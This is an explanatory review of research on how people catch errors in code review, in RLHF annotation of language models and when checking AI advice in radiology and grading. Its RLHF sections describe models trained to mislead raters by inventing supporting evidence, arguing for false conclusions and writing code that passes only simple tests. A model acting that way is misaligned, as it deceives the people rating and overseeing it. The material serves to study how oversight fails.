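In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, set out a highly structured process called code inspection, in which reviewers met to go through the code. Most organisations now use a lighter version, in which reviewers work separately, when they have time, and look mainly at what has changed. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) note in *Less is More* that the lighter version avoids some of the inefficiency of inspections but also drops the checks that kept their results reliable. Findings about inspections may therefore not apply to modern review.

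### What reviewers find

Most of the defects that code reviewers find make the code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the software visibly does. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews, and about 75% were of this kind. Fixing them is useful, but a manager who counts "defects found" will mostly be counting these rather than bugs that change the software's behavior. The 75% figure also isn't a catch rate, because it doesn't include the bugs that reviewers missed.

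A large number of comments is also poor evidence that reviewers have caught the errors. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The comments may still have been useful, since complicated files probably get more comments and have more bugs.

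### Telling reviewers what to look for

A single instruction can make a large difference. Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. One wrote users' passwords to an error log in plain text, and the other protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. Each participant received one of four sets of instructions, chosen at random.

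| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

People with security instructions found 54% of the flaws, about four and a half times the 12% found by people without them. The paper's headline figure, that they were eight times more likely to find a flaw, is a ratio of odds rather than of these percentages.

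The instruction must have worked mainly by changing what people paid attention to, because it included a definition of a software vulnerability but didn't explain that MD5 is weak. The participants' own explanations fit this. Those who missed the logged passwords without the instruction most often said they had concentrated on something else, such as the structure of the code. Most of those who got the instruction and still missed the weak algorithm blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. So an instruction helps reviewers who would recognise the flaw if they looked for it, but other reviewers need to learn about the flaw first.

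The experiment can't show whether the extra attention to security made reviewers miss other bugs, because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. They also didn't report a false alarm rate. In the airport-style experiments described earlier, students who saw more planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the same might happen here. An experiment cited in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence against this worry. Reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug, which reminded them of a kind of bug they don't usually look for and did not make them overlook other kinds.

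### Checklists and assigned perspectives

The checklists in the table produced no measurable gain, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. Some developers ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished. Others read it but didn't know enough to answer, and one person thought MD5 was a good choice. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 15 percentage points.

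Earlier research on checklists is also mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant difference.

A more elaborate checklist did no better in an experiment with 67 professional Java developers in India. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave one group no guidance, another an 18-item checklist, and a third a guided checklist, in which software led them through the same items for one piece of code at a time. Every developer reviewed three code changes containing 22 defects in total.

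| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A (9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B (10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Average catch rate | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Median total time | 42 minutes | 46 minutes | 53 minutes |

The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change and the plain checklist with large change B, but neither had a clear effect overall. People using the guided checklist took longer, but their ratings of how demanding the work was did not differ reliably from those of people without guidance. Catch rates were so low that the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

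The professionals may have done so badly partly because about 72% of them didn't commonly review code and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They also understood little of what they were reading, answering an average of 1.45 out of four comprehension questions correctly on large change A. A checklist can direct a reviewer to a particular method, but the reviewer still has to work out what the method is supposed to do.

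Reviewers who share a checklist may also miss the same bugs. Perspective-based reading tries to avoid this by having each team member read in a different role, as a tester, a developer or a user of the software. *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* reports on three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Teams with assigned perspectives found more distinct defects than teams with checklists. The studies lacked full random assignment, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

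In theory, the roles spread a team's attention across different parts of the problem without adding to anyone's knowledge, so people in different roles should find different defects. But an experiment on requirements documents, which describe what software should do, found no significant difference in the defects that three perspectives covered. The benefit may instead come from the extra effort of doing something with the text, such as devising tests for it, rather than just reading it. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also note that not all studies support step-by-step reading strategies and that reviewers seem to accept checklists more readily.

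### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. To find out whether this matters, Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people, 72 of them software developers, review a change with five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, choosing at random which bug went where. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program overcharge for shipping to Britain.

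When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. For the shipping bug, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. For both bugs combined, they were 57% and 40%.

Fregnan and colleagues report that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the discount bug when it was in the last file rather than the first. Rahman and colleagues misreport this as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, and omit that the effect was unclear for the other bug.

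The order changed how much time people spent on each file. The first was visible on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Since the order was random, it can't have changed what people knew. Most participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them, so a lab can't rely on reviewers to notice this problem in their own work.

Records from real projects show the same pattern, but the effect looks much smaller. In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Position may not be the only cause of this difference, because files with names late in the alphabet may differ in what they do. The rates are also so high that they probably include many bugs unrelated to the change under review.

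A tool could put the riskiest files first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest. When two people review the same change, it could also show them the files in opposite orders. The English mammography trial found no benefit from opposite orders, but its readers' performance declined little or not at all over a batch. Moving some files earlier may not always reduce the attention reviewers give to the others. In an experiment described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers who read the automated tests before the code they test found more of the defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion of those in the rest of the code.

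### How much to review at once

A popular rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and to stop after an hour. It comes from SmartBear, which sells code-review software and studied 50 developers using its product at Cisco. The study covered 2,500 reviews over ten months and finished in May 2006, according to SmartBear's own summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, and fewer when they read quickly.

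Defects found per 1,000 lines can't show what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. The measure also makes short reviews look better. Someone who finds one defect in 10 lines scores 100, while someone who finds four in 400 lines scores 10, even if neither missed any.

The data behind the 400-line limit are also thin. *A bogus study on code review* (2017), a blog post, traced the graph to SmartBear's full report. SmartBear had counted defects in a random sample of 300 reviews, but the blogger could find only 213 on the graph, and only two of those covered more than 400 lines. Reviewers found no defects in 147 of the 213, and nearly all of those 147 covered 100 lines or fewer. The blogger goes too far in thinking this contradicts SmartBear's advice, since many short changes may contain no defects. The blogger still thinks the advice is mostly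 right, but not supported by these data.

The one-hour limit comes mainly from combining two other limits: 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. SmartBear adds that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes. But the English mammogram readers worked for about two hours with no reliable fall in the cancers they caught, so not all careful checking gets worse after that long.

Rahman and colleagues have much more data on size. Pull requests with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and both very small and very large ones had higher rates. The researchers suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that people often make tiny changes to files that were already causing trouble. Each additional file also reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Going from five files to 15 would therefore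 cut those odds by about 60%:

0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Some of this may be harmless, because large pull requests often repeat one trivial edit across many files.

The number of lines may not be the right thing to limit. In the experiment with the Indian developers, people found 7.5% of the defects in large change A, where they saw 490 lines, but only 2.4% in large change B, where they saw 233 lines with more complicated logic. The two changes contained different defects, so they aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest considering how much a reviewer has to keep in mind at once. Smaller changes are probably easier to review, but there is no good evidence for any particular cut-off.

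Another of SmartBear's findings matters more now that AI agents describe their own changes. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have merely checked that the code matched the notes without asking whether it was right. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. Planting the same bug in code with and without notes would be a much better test, and it would be easy to repeat with AI-written explanations.

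### What makes a good code reviewer

Years of experience did little to predict how well reviewers found defects in these experiments. Braz and colleagues found no reliable link between years of professional or Java programming and finding either security flaw, and Fregnan and colleagues found none between experience and finding either bug. In the Indian experiment, people with more experience of Java and code review found the work less demanding, but experience didn't reliably predict how many defects they found.

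Experience may still help reviewers who know the code. Fregnan's and Braz's teams wrote new code for their experiments so that nobody would have the advantage of knowing it already. At work, an experienced reviewer may know that a function has failed before, or that another part of the program depends on it. The Indian developers reviewed changes to a real text editor, and those who had used it or worked on it did no better, but there were only about eleven of them.

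Research on expert reviewers also suggests that understanding matters. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) studied people recommended by others as great reviewers, observing them as they reviewed real changes and then interviewing them. The reviewers used whatever strategy helped them understand and evaluate the change, rather than following a fixed procedure. The study had no comparison group of poor reviewers, so we can't tell whether this approach is what makes them good.

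Specific security knowledge and the habit of using it may matter more than general awareness. Participants said that security knowledge was important, and the only person who found the logged passwords without being told to look for security flaws worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. But once Braz and colleagues accounted for other factors, general familiarity with vulnerabilities did not reliably predict success. People who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the logged passwords, as were those who spent longer on the review.

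Working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, seems to help reviewers find bugs that involve several separate parts of the code. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment with 50 participants. According to Fregnan's summary, people with more working memory were better at finding these bugs, but the link with other defects was weak. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that training can't do much to improve working memory. It may be more practical to have the review tool show related pieces of code together than to hire people for their memory.

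### When AI writes the code

All the experiments above planted bugs in code that people had written. AI-written code adds a problem of volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement, and by the end of the study AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

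The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages and the growth in volume cover the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

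AI-written changes attracted about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. The overall decline in scrutiny therefore seems to come from the number of changes rather than from less careful review of AI-written ones, though people may also have chosen to label safer or more complicated changes as AI-written.

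Despite all this, the share of changes that programmers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. The revert rate depends on how many changes contain bugs as well as how many of those bugs reviewers catch, so it can't be used alone to judge whether the remaining review was good enough. Suppose that 10% of changes used to contain a serious bug and reviewers caught 60% of those, so 4% of changes went through with a bug. If AI tools then halve the share of changes with bugs to 5%, and overworked reviewers catch only 20% of them, 4% still go through. The revert rate would stay the same even though the reviewers' catch rate had fallen by two thirds. The company's AI reviewers may also have caught bugs that people used to catch.

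A revert also requires somebody to notice the bug and decide to undo the whole change. Programmers can write a fix instead, and some bugs cause no visible trouble for months. He and colleagues looked for extra fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no sign of them. But they couldn't tell which fix belonged to which change, and they acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and incidents. They interpret the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady, and each developer was making 1.4 times as many reverts as before.

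A company could test how well its reviewers check AI-written code by planting known bugs in some of it, including in changes that an AI tool has already approved. Three of the people who missed the weak algorithm in Braz's experiment said finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one had assumed somebody else would assess security separately. Reviewers may be even more likely to assume this when an AI tool has already looked at the code.

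## Annotators who rate language models

An annotator who misses an error in a chatbot's answer can do more lasting damage than a code reviewer who misses a bug. Labs train models on annotators' ratings, so a missed error can lead the model to make more errors of the same kind.

### How a missed error becomes a reward

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers, as OpenAI called its annotators, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that get high scores. The gap between two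 answers' scores corresponds to the odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other:

score of A − score of B = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

Suppose answer A is wrong but confident and well written, and answer B is right but clumsy. If 40% of labelers notice the error and choose B, and the other 60% choose A for its style, A's score will be higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. Training will push the model towards answers like A. If the labelers who missed the error had chosen at random, B would have won 70% of the comparisons. So a missed error does the most harm when the wrong answer is more attractive in some other way.

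RLHF can push a model towards the kinds of mistakes its raters overlook, so annotators may catch a smaller share of mistakes in this year's model than they did in last year's. Radiologists don't have this problem, because tumours don't adapt to what goes unnoticed on a scan.

### How OpenAI chose its labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognising harmful outputs, and chose those who did well on a screening test. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, the test mainly measured whether candidates agreed with the researchers about which content was sensitive and how to rank answers. About 90% of the contractors had a university degree, and 75% were under 35. They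 went through onboarding, got detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

None of this directly measured how well labelers caught factual errors. OpenAI also told them to prioritize helpfulness when they produced the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that labelers were carefully selected. The comparison also doesn't show that screening made things worse, since the test measured other qualities and the groups may have differed in other ways.

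It is also weak evidence of accuracy. If every comparison had one right answer and labelers made independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each was right about 84% of the time:

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

If they shared mistakes, the true figure would be lower. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes two common criteria for screening annotators, agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts. Agreement with experts is the better criterion if the experts are right, but it has the same weakness as content moderators' audits, because people who share the experts' mistakes get the best scores.

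Outsiders can't easily tell how labs choose annotators now, or how far they have replaced general contractors with specialists. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information from OpenAI about its annotators for GPT-4 and later work. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that academic papers presenting new datasets also describe their annotators' backgrounds sparsely and inconsistently.

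### Confident wording

Annotators seem to trust text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A lab that collects only an overall preference may therefore get a training signal that gives little weight to factual accuracy.

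The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to judge the crowdworkers' accuracy. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer.

People seem to have shifted their criterion, flagging errors more readily when the tone was hesitant and less readily when it was confident. But the study compared overall error rates, so it can't show how well people distinguished particular errors from correct statements. The researchers also knew the hypothesis when they set the standard.

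A later study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem isn't limited to tone. People who evaluated several chatbots in three rounds often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, so they accepted some well-formed wrong answers as credible.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

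*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that RLHF can exploit raters' weaknesses. The researchers applied a standard form of RLHF to small language models and had people judge the answers from before and after. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program, which they could run on their own test cases.

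For the questions, the researchers tried two sources of reward: people's ratings of answers and arguments like these, and general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers caught, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
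| Questions, general preferences | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, simple tests | Down 18 points | 31% → 46% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. People judging the answers about passages did no better than chance, and possibly worse. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people usually check for.

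The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and the evaluators would have had to read at about five times the normal speed to finish one in the time allowed. They could only search for relevant parts, which makes selective quotation very effective. With more time, they might have caught many more errors. The experiment also used models with about seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in today's much larger models.

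In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed simple tests, and the evaluators accepted them. A lab whose annotators always check the same few things risks a similar result.

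### Experts who check an AI judge

Labs also use AI models to rate outputs, and people then have to check the ratings. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well 12 people with teaching experience could check them. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

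The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. That is a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the professional airport screeners, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The catch rate rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors. Experts caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

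Several features of the test should have made errors easier to catch. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors, the experts were told to verify rather than copy, and the researchers excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video. However, an expert who gave a neutral answer about a planted error was counted as having missed it.

Experts often disagreed with a false score without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted false score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between detection and revision, but experts would be wrong to change a sound rating because someone else's was bad.

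If a lab records only the final ratings, it can't tell whether an expert noticed the AI's error, so it should also record whether the expert agreed with the AI.

### Checking figures that an AI extracted

*Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) reports the largest experiment on annotators who check AI suggestions. The researchers showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A figure that an AI had supposedly extracted appeared above each table, and the participant had to accept it or mark it as incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong.

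The researchers varied three factors, each with two versions, and randomly assigned people to one of the eight combinations. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work after flagging | Just flag the figure, or also type the right one | With typing, people flagged less: they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones |
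| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

Having to type a correction seems to have made people more reluctant to flag anything, but not less accurate. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. If missed errors are a serious problem, a lab should let annotators flag an error with one click and have somebody else correct it, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

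The bonus was more than a third of the £1.95 base payment, but nine in ten people would not get it. A bonus that was larger or easier to earn might have worked. The researchers also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the task's difficulty limited them.

The results for different kinds of error support this explanation. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Shafto's proofreaders similarly found most spelling errors but missed most errors of meaning. Extra effort can't replace missing knowledge, which is a good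 reason to hire annotators who know the subject.

### Would it help to make annotators more sceptical?

Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative attitudes caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall. According to the abstract of the Harvard Data Science Review version, also called *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors.

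These findings don't establish that labs should teach annotators to distrust AI, because the study didn't assign attitudes at random and only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. Sceptical people may know more about data or read more carefully. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but this can't remove every difference. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are good at noticing AI mistakes have more reason to become sceptical.

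The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This lowered their scores only slightly in this experiment because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. If scepticism raised the catch rate by five percentage points and the false alarm rate by three, accuracy would rise by about 1.6 points when 57% of items were wrong. It would fall by about 2.6 points when only 5% were wrong, though catching more errors may still be worth the lower accuracy.

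The experiment showed a random half of the participants three wrong suggestions at the start. This should have lowered their trust in the AI, but they did no better afterwards. Some may not have noticed the errors, since nobody told them the suggestions were wrong. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a bad first impression makes people better checkers.

A lab would do better to test applicants on items from the actual task with known answers, which measure the skill directly, than to select them by their attitudes. It could still use attitudes without knowing why they predict performance.

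### What quizzes and attention checks screen out

*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly thorough procedure from Google DeepMind for annotators judging AI-written feedback on short stories. Annotators first completed a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. They also had to write their own feedback on each story before seeing the AI's, which encouraged them to read the story carefully. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each annotator agreed with others and how long they took, and graded the work of anyone who stood out. They discarded and replaced about 360 responses, roughly 6% of the total.

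The study had no unscreened group, so it can't show how much the procedure helped. A quiz on three stories can detect someone who has misunderstood the instructions, but it can't measure skill precisely. If a quiz had three independent questions and required a perfect score, someone who is right 70% of the time would pass about one attempt in three, and someone who is right 90% of the time would fail more than a quarter of the time. Rashkin's quiz asked several questions about each story, which helps, but a lab that wants to rank applicants needs dozens of items.

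Attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading, are even easier than quizzes. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. In one check, the text praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the checks, although the researchers had recruited native English speakers with good approval ratings, run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

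Many of these annotators marked correct passages as errors. Experts at the hotel company examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long hotel description assumed the AI had made it up.

Attention checks can remove annotators who aren't reading, but passing one doesn't make someone a good reviewer. Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators rated it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Yet annotators in their experiments overlooked factual errors, particularly in text that sounded confident. Someone can read attentively and still lack the knowledge or time to check a claim.

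### When labelled examples don't help

Solved examples did not help annotators in one small study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). Seven computer science graduate students read an AI model's written reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. Students given 100 examples with the right answers to study first did worse than those given none.

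In interviews afterwards, annotators said they relied on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning or particular transition phrases. One said it would have taken 20 hours to study the examples properly. With only seven people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to the final answer, so people may have had little to learn from it.

Airport screeners did learn from labelled images, but their program also highlighted the weapon and offered information about it, while the students had only the examples and their labels. Explaining why each answer was right might have kept the students from inventing their own rules, although the study didn't test this.

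### AI critics

Another approach is to give annotators a model that looks for errors. In 2024, OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Newer systems can sometimes find errors that a whole group of people miss. One video in Dong's study included the false claim that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, a stage of cell division. Cells copy it before division begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation, including one who commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

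Critics differ greatly in how readily they flag possible errors. In the hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check that most crowdworkers failed. But o3-mini reported very few errors, though its reports were accurate. GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons. These models are now old, but false alarms matter with any critic because annotators have to check each one, which leaves less time to look for errors the critic missed.

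Critic models, like people, are weak at spotting omissions. Rashkin and colleagues damaged short stories in several ways and asked eight models for feedback. The models called 23% of the undamaged stories perfect, and 21% of those with a missing sentence, so by this measure they could barely tell the two apart. They did better with stories garbled by repeated translation, calling only 13% perfect. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer tools in Litvak's test also failed to catch deletions. Annotators who work with a critic should probably spend more of their own time looking for what an answer leaves out.

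A critic that finds planted errors may also miss errors that arise naturally. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified code from a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on misleading answers that resulted from ordinary RLHF. A lab should therefore test its critics on mistakes from its own trained models, including mistakes that annotators originally approved.

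## Reviewers who can see an AI's answer or advice

Many reviewers see an AI's opinion before they give their own verdict. A radiologist may see a suspicion score beside a scan, and a teacher may see a suggested mark for an exercise. Averaging results over all items mixes the help reviewers get from correct opinions with the harm from misleading ones. The most useful experiments report separately how people do on the items the AI got wrong, since only there can a reviewer correct the AI.

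### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experience protects reviewers only slightly against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

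| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the journal's press release, gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time, and the inexperienced ones about 62%.

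The difference between the two columns probably overstates the harm, because part of it may come from right suggestions raising accuracy. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how accurate they would have been without one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. A more accurate AI would mislead people less often, but each wrong suggestion might be harder to catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

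Experience seems to help most against false alarms. When the suggested rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards the AI, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of a group of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

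A reader can check a false mark by looking at the marked spot, but when the AI overlooks a cancer, there is no mark to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake with commercial software. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it, a fall from ten cancers to five or six.

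False marks did not do the same damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI showed three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers flagged this mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

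Readers therefore flagged less in both groups of cases, which suggests that they may have applied a stricter criterion and also paid less attention to unmarked areas. Eye tracking showed that their fixations on the cancers the AI had missed fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately filled almost half of the test with AI mistakes. Its findings are compatible with the MASAI trial, in which AI support increased the number of cancers found, because an AI that marks many cancers can raise the total even if readers miss more of the ones it does not mark.

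### AI advice and human advice

Wrong advice from people can mislead reviewers too. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled either as an AI's or as a human expert's. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that whether a suggested mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's mattered for one kind of error. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a checklist of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and asked for their own mark. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which should have earned an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, which should have earned a 2, so the suggestion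 was too lenient. Software randomly chose the exercise and label each teacher saw.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as an AI's, a 14% larger gap. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points under either label, with no reliable difference.

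The suggested mark may have influenced the teachers' marks much more than its label did. The suggestion was three points off, and under either label the teachers' marks were off by about half that or more, even though the checklist let them work out the fair mark by counting. But every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how far off their marks would have been without one.

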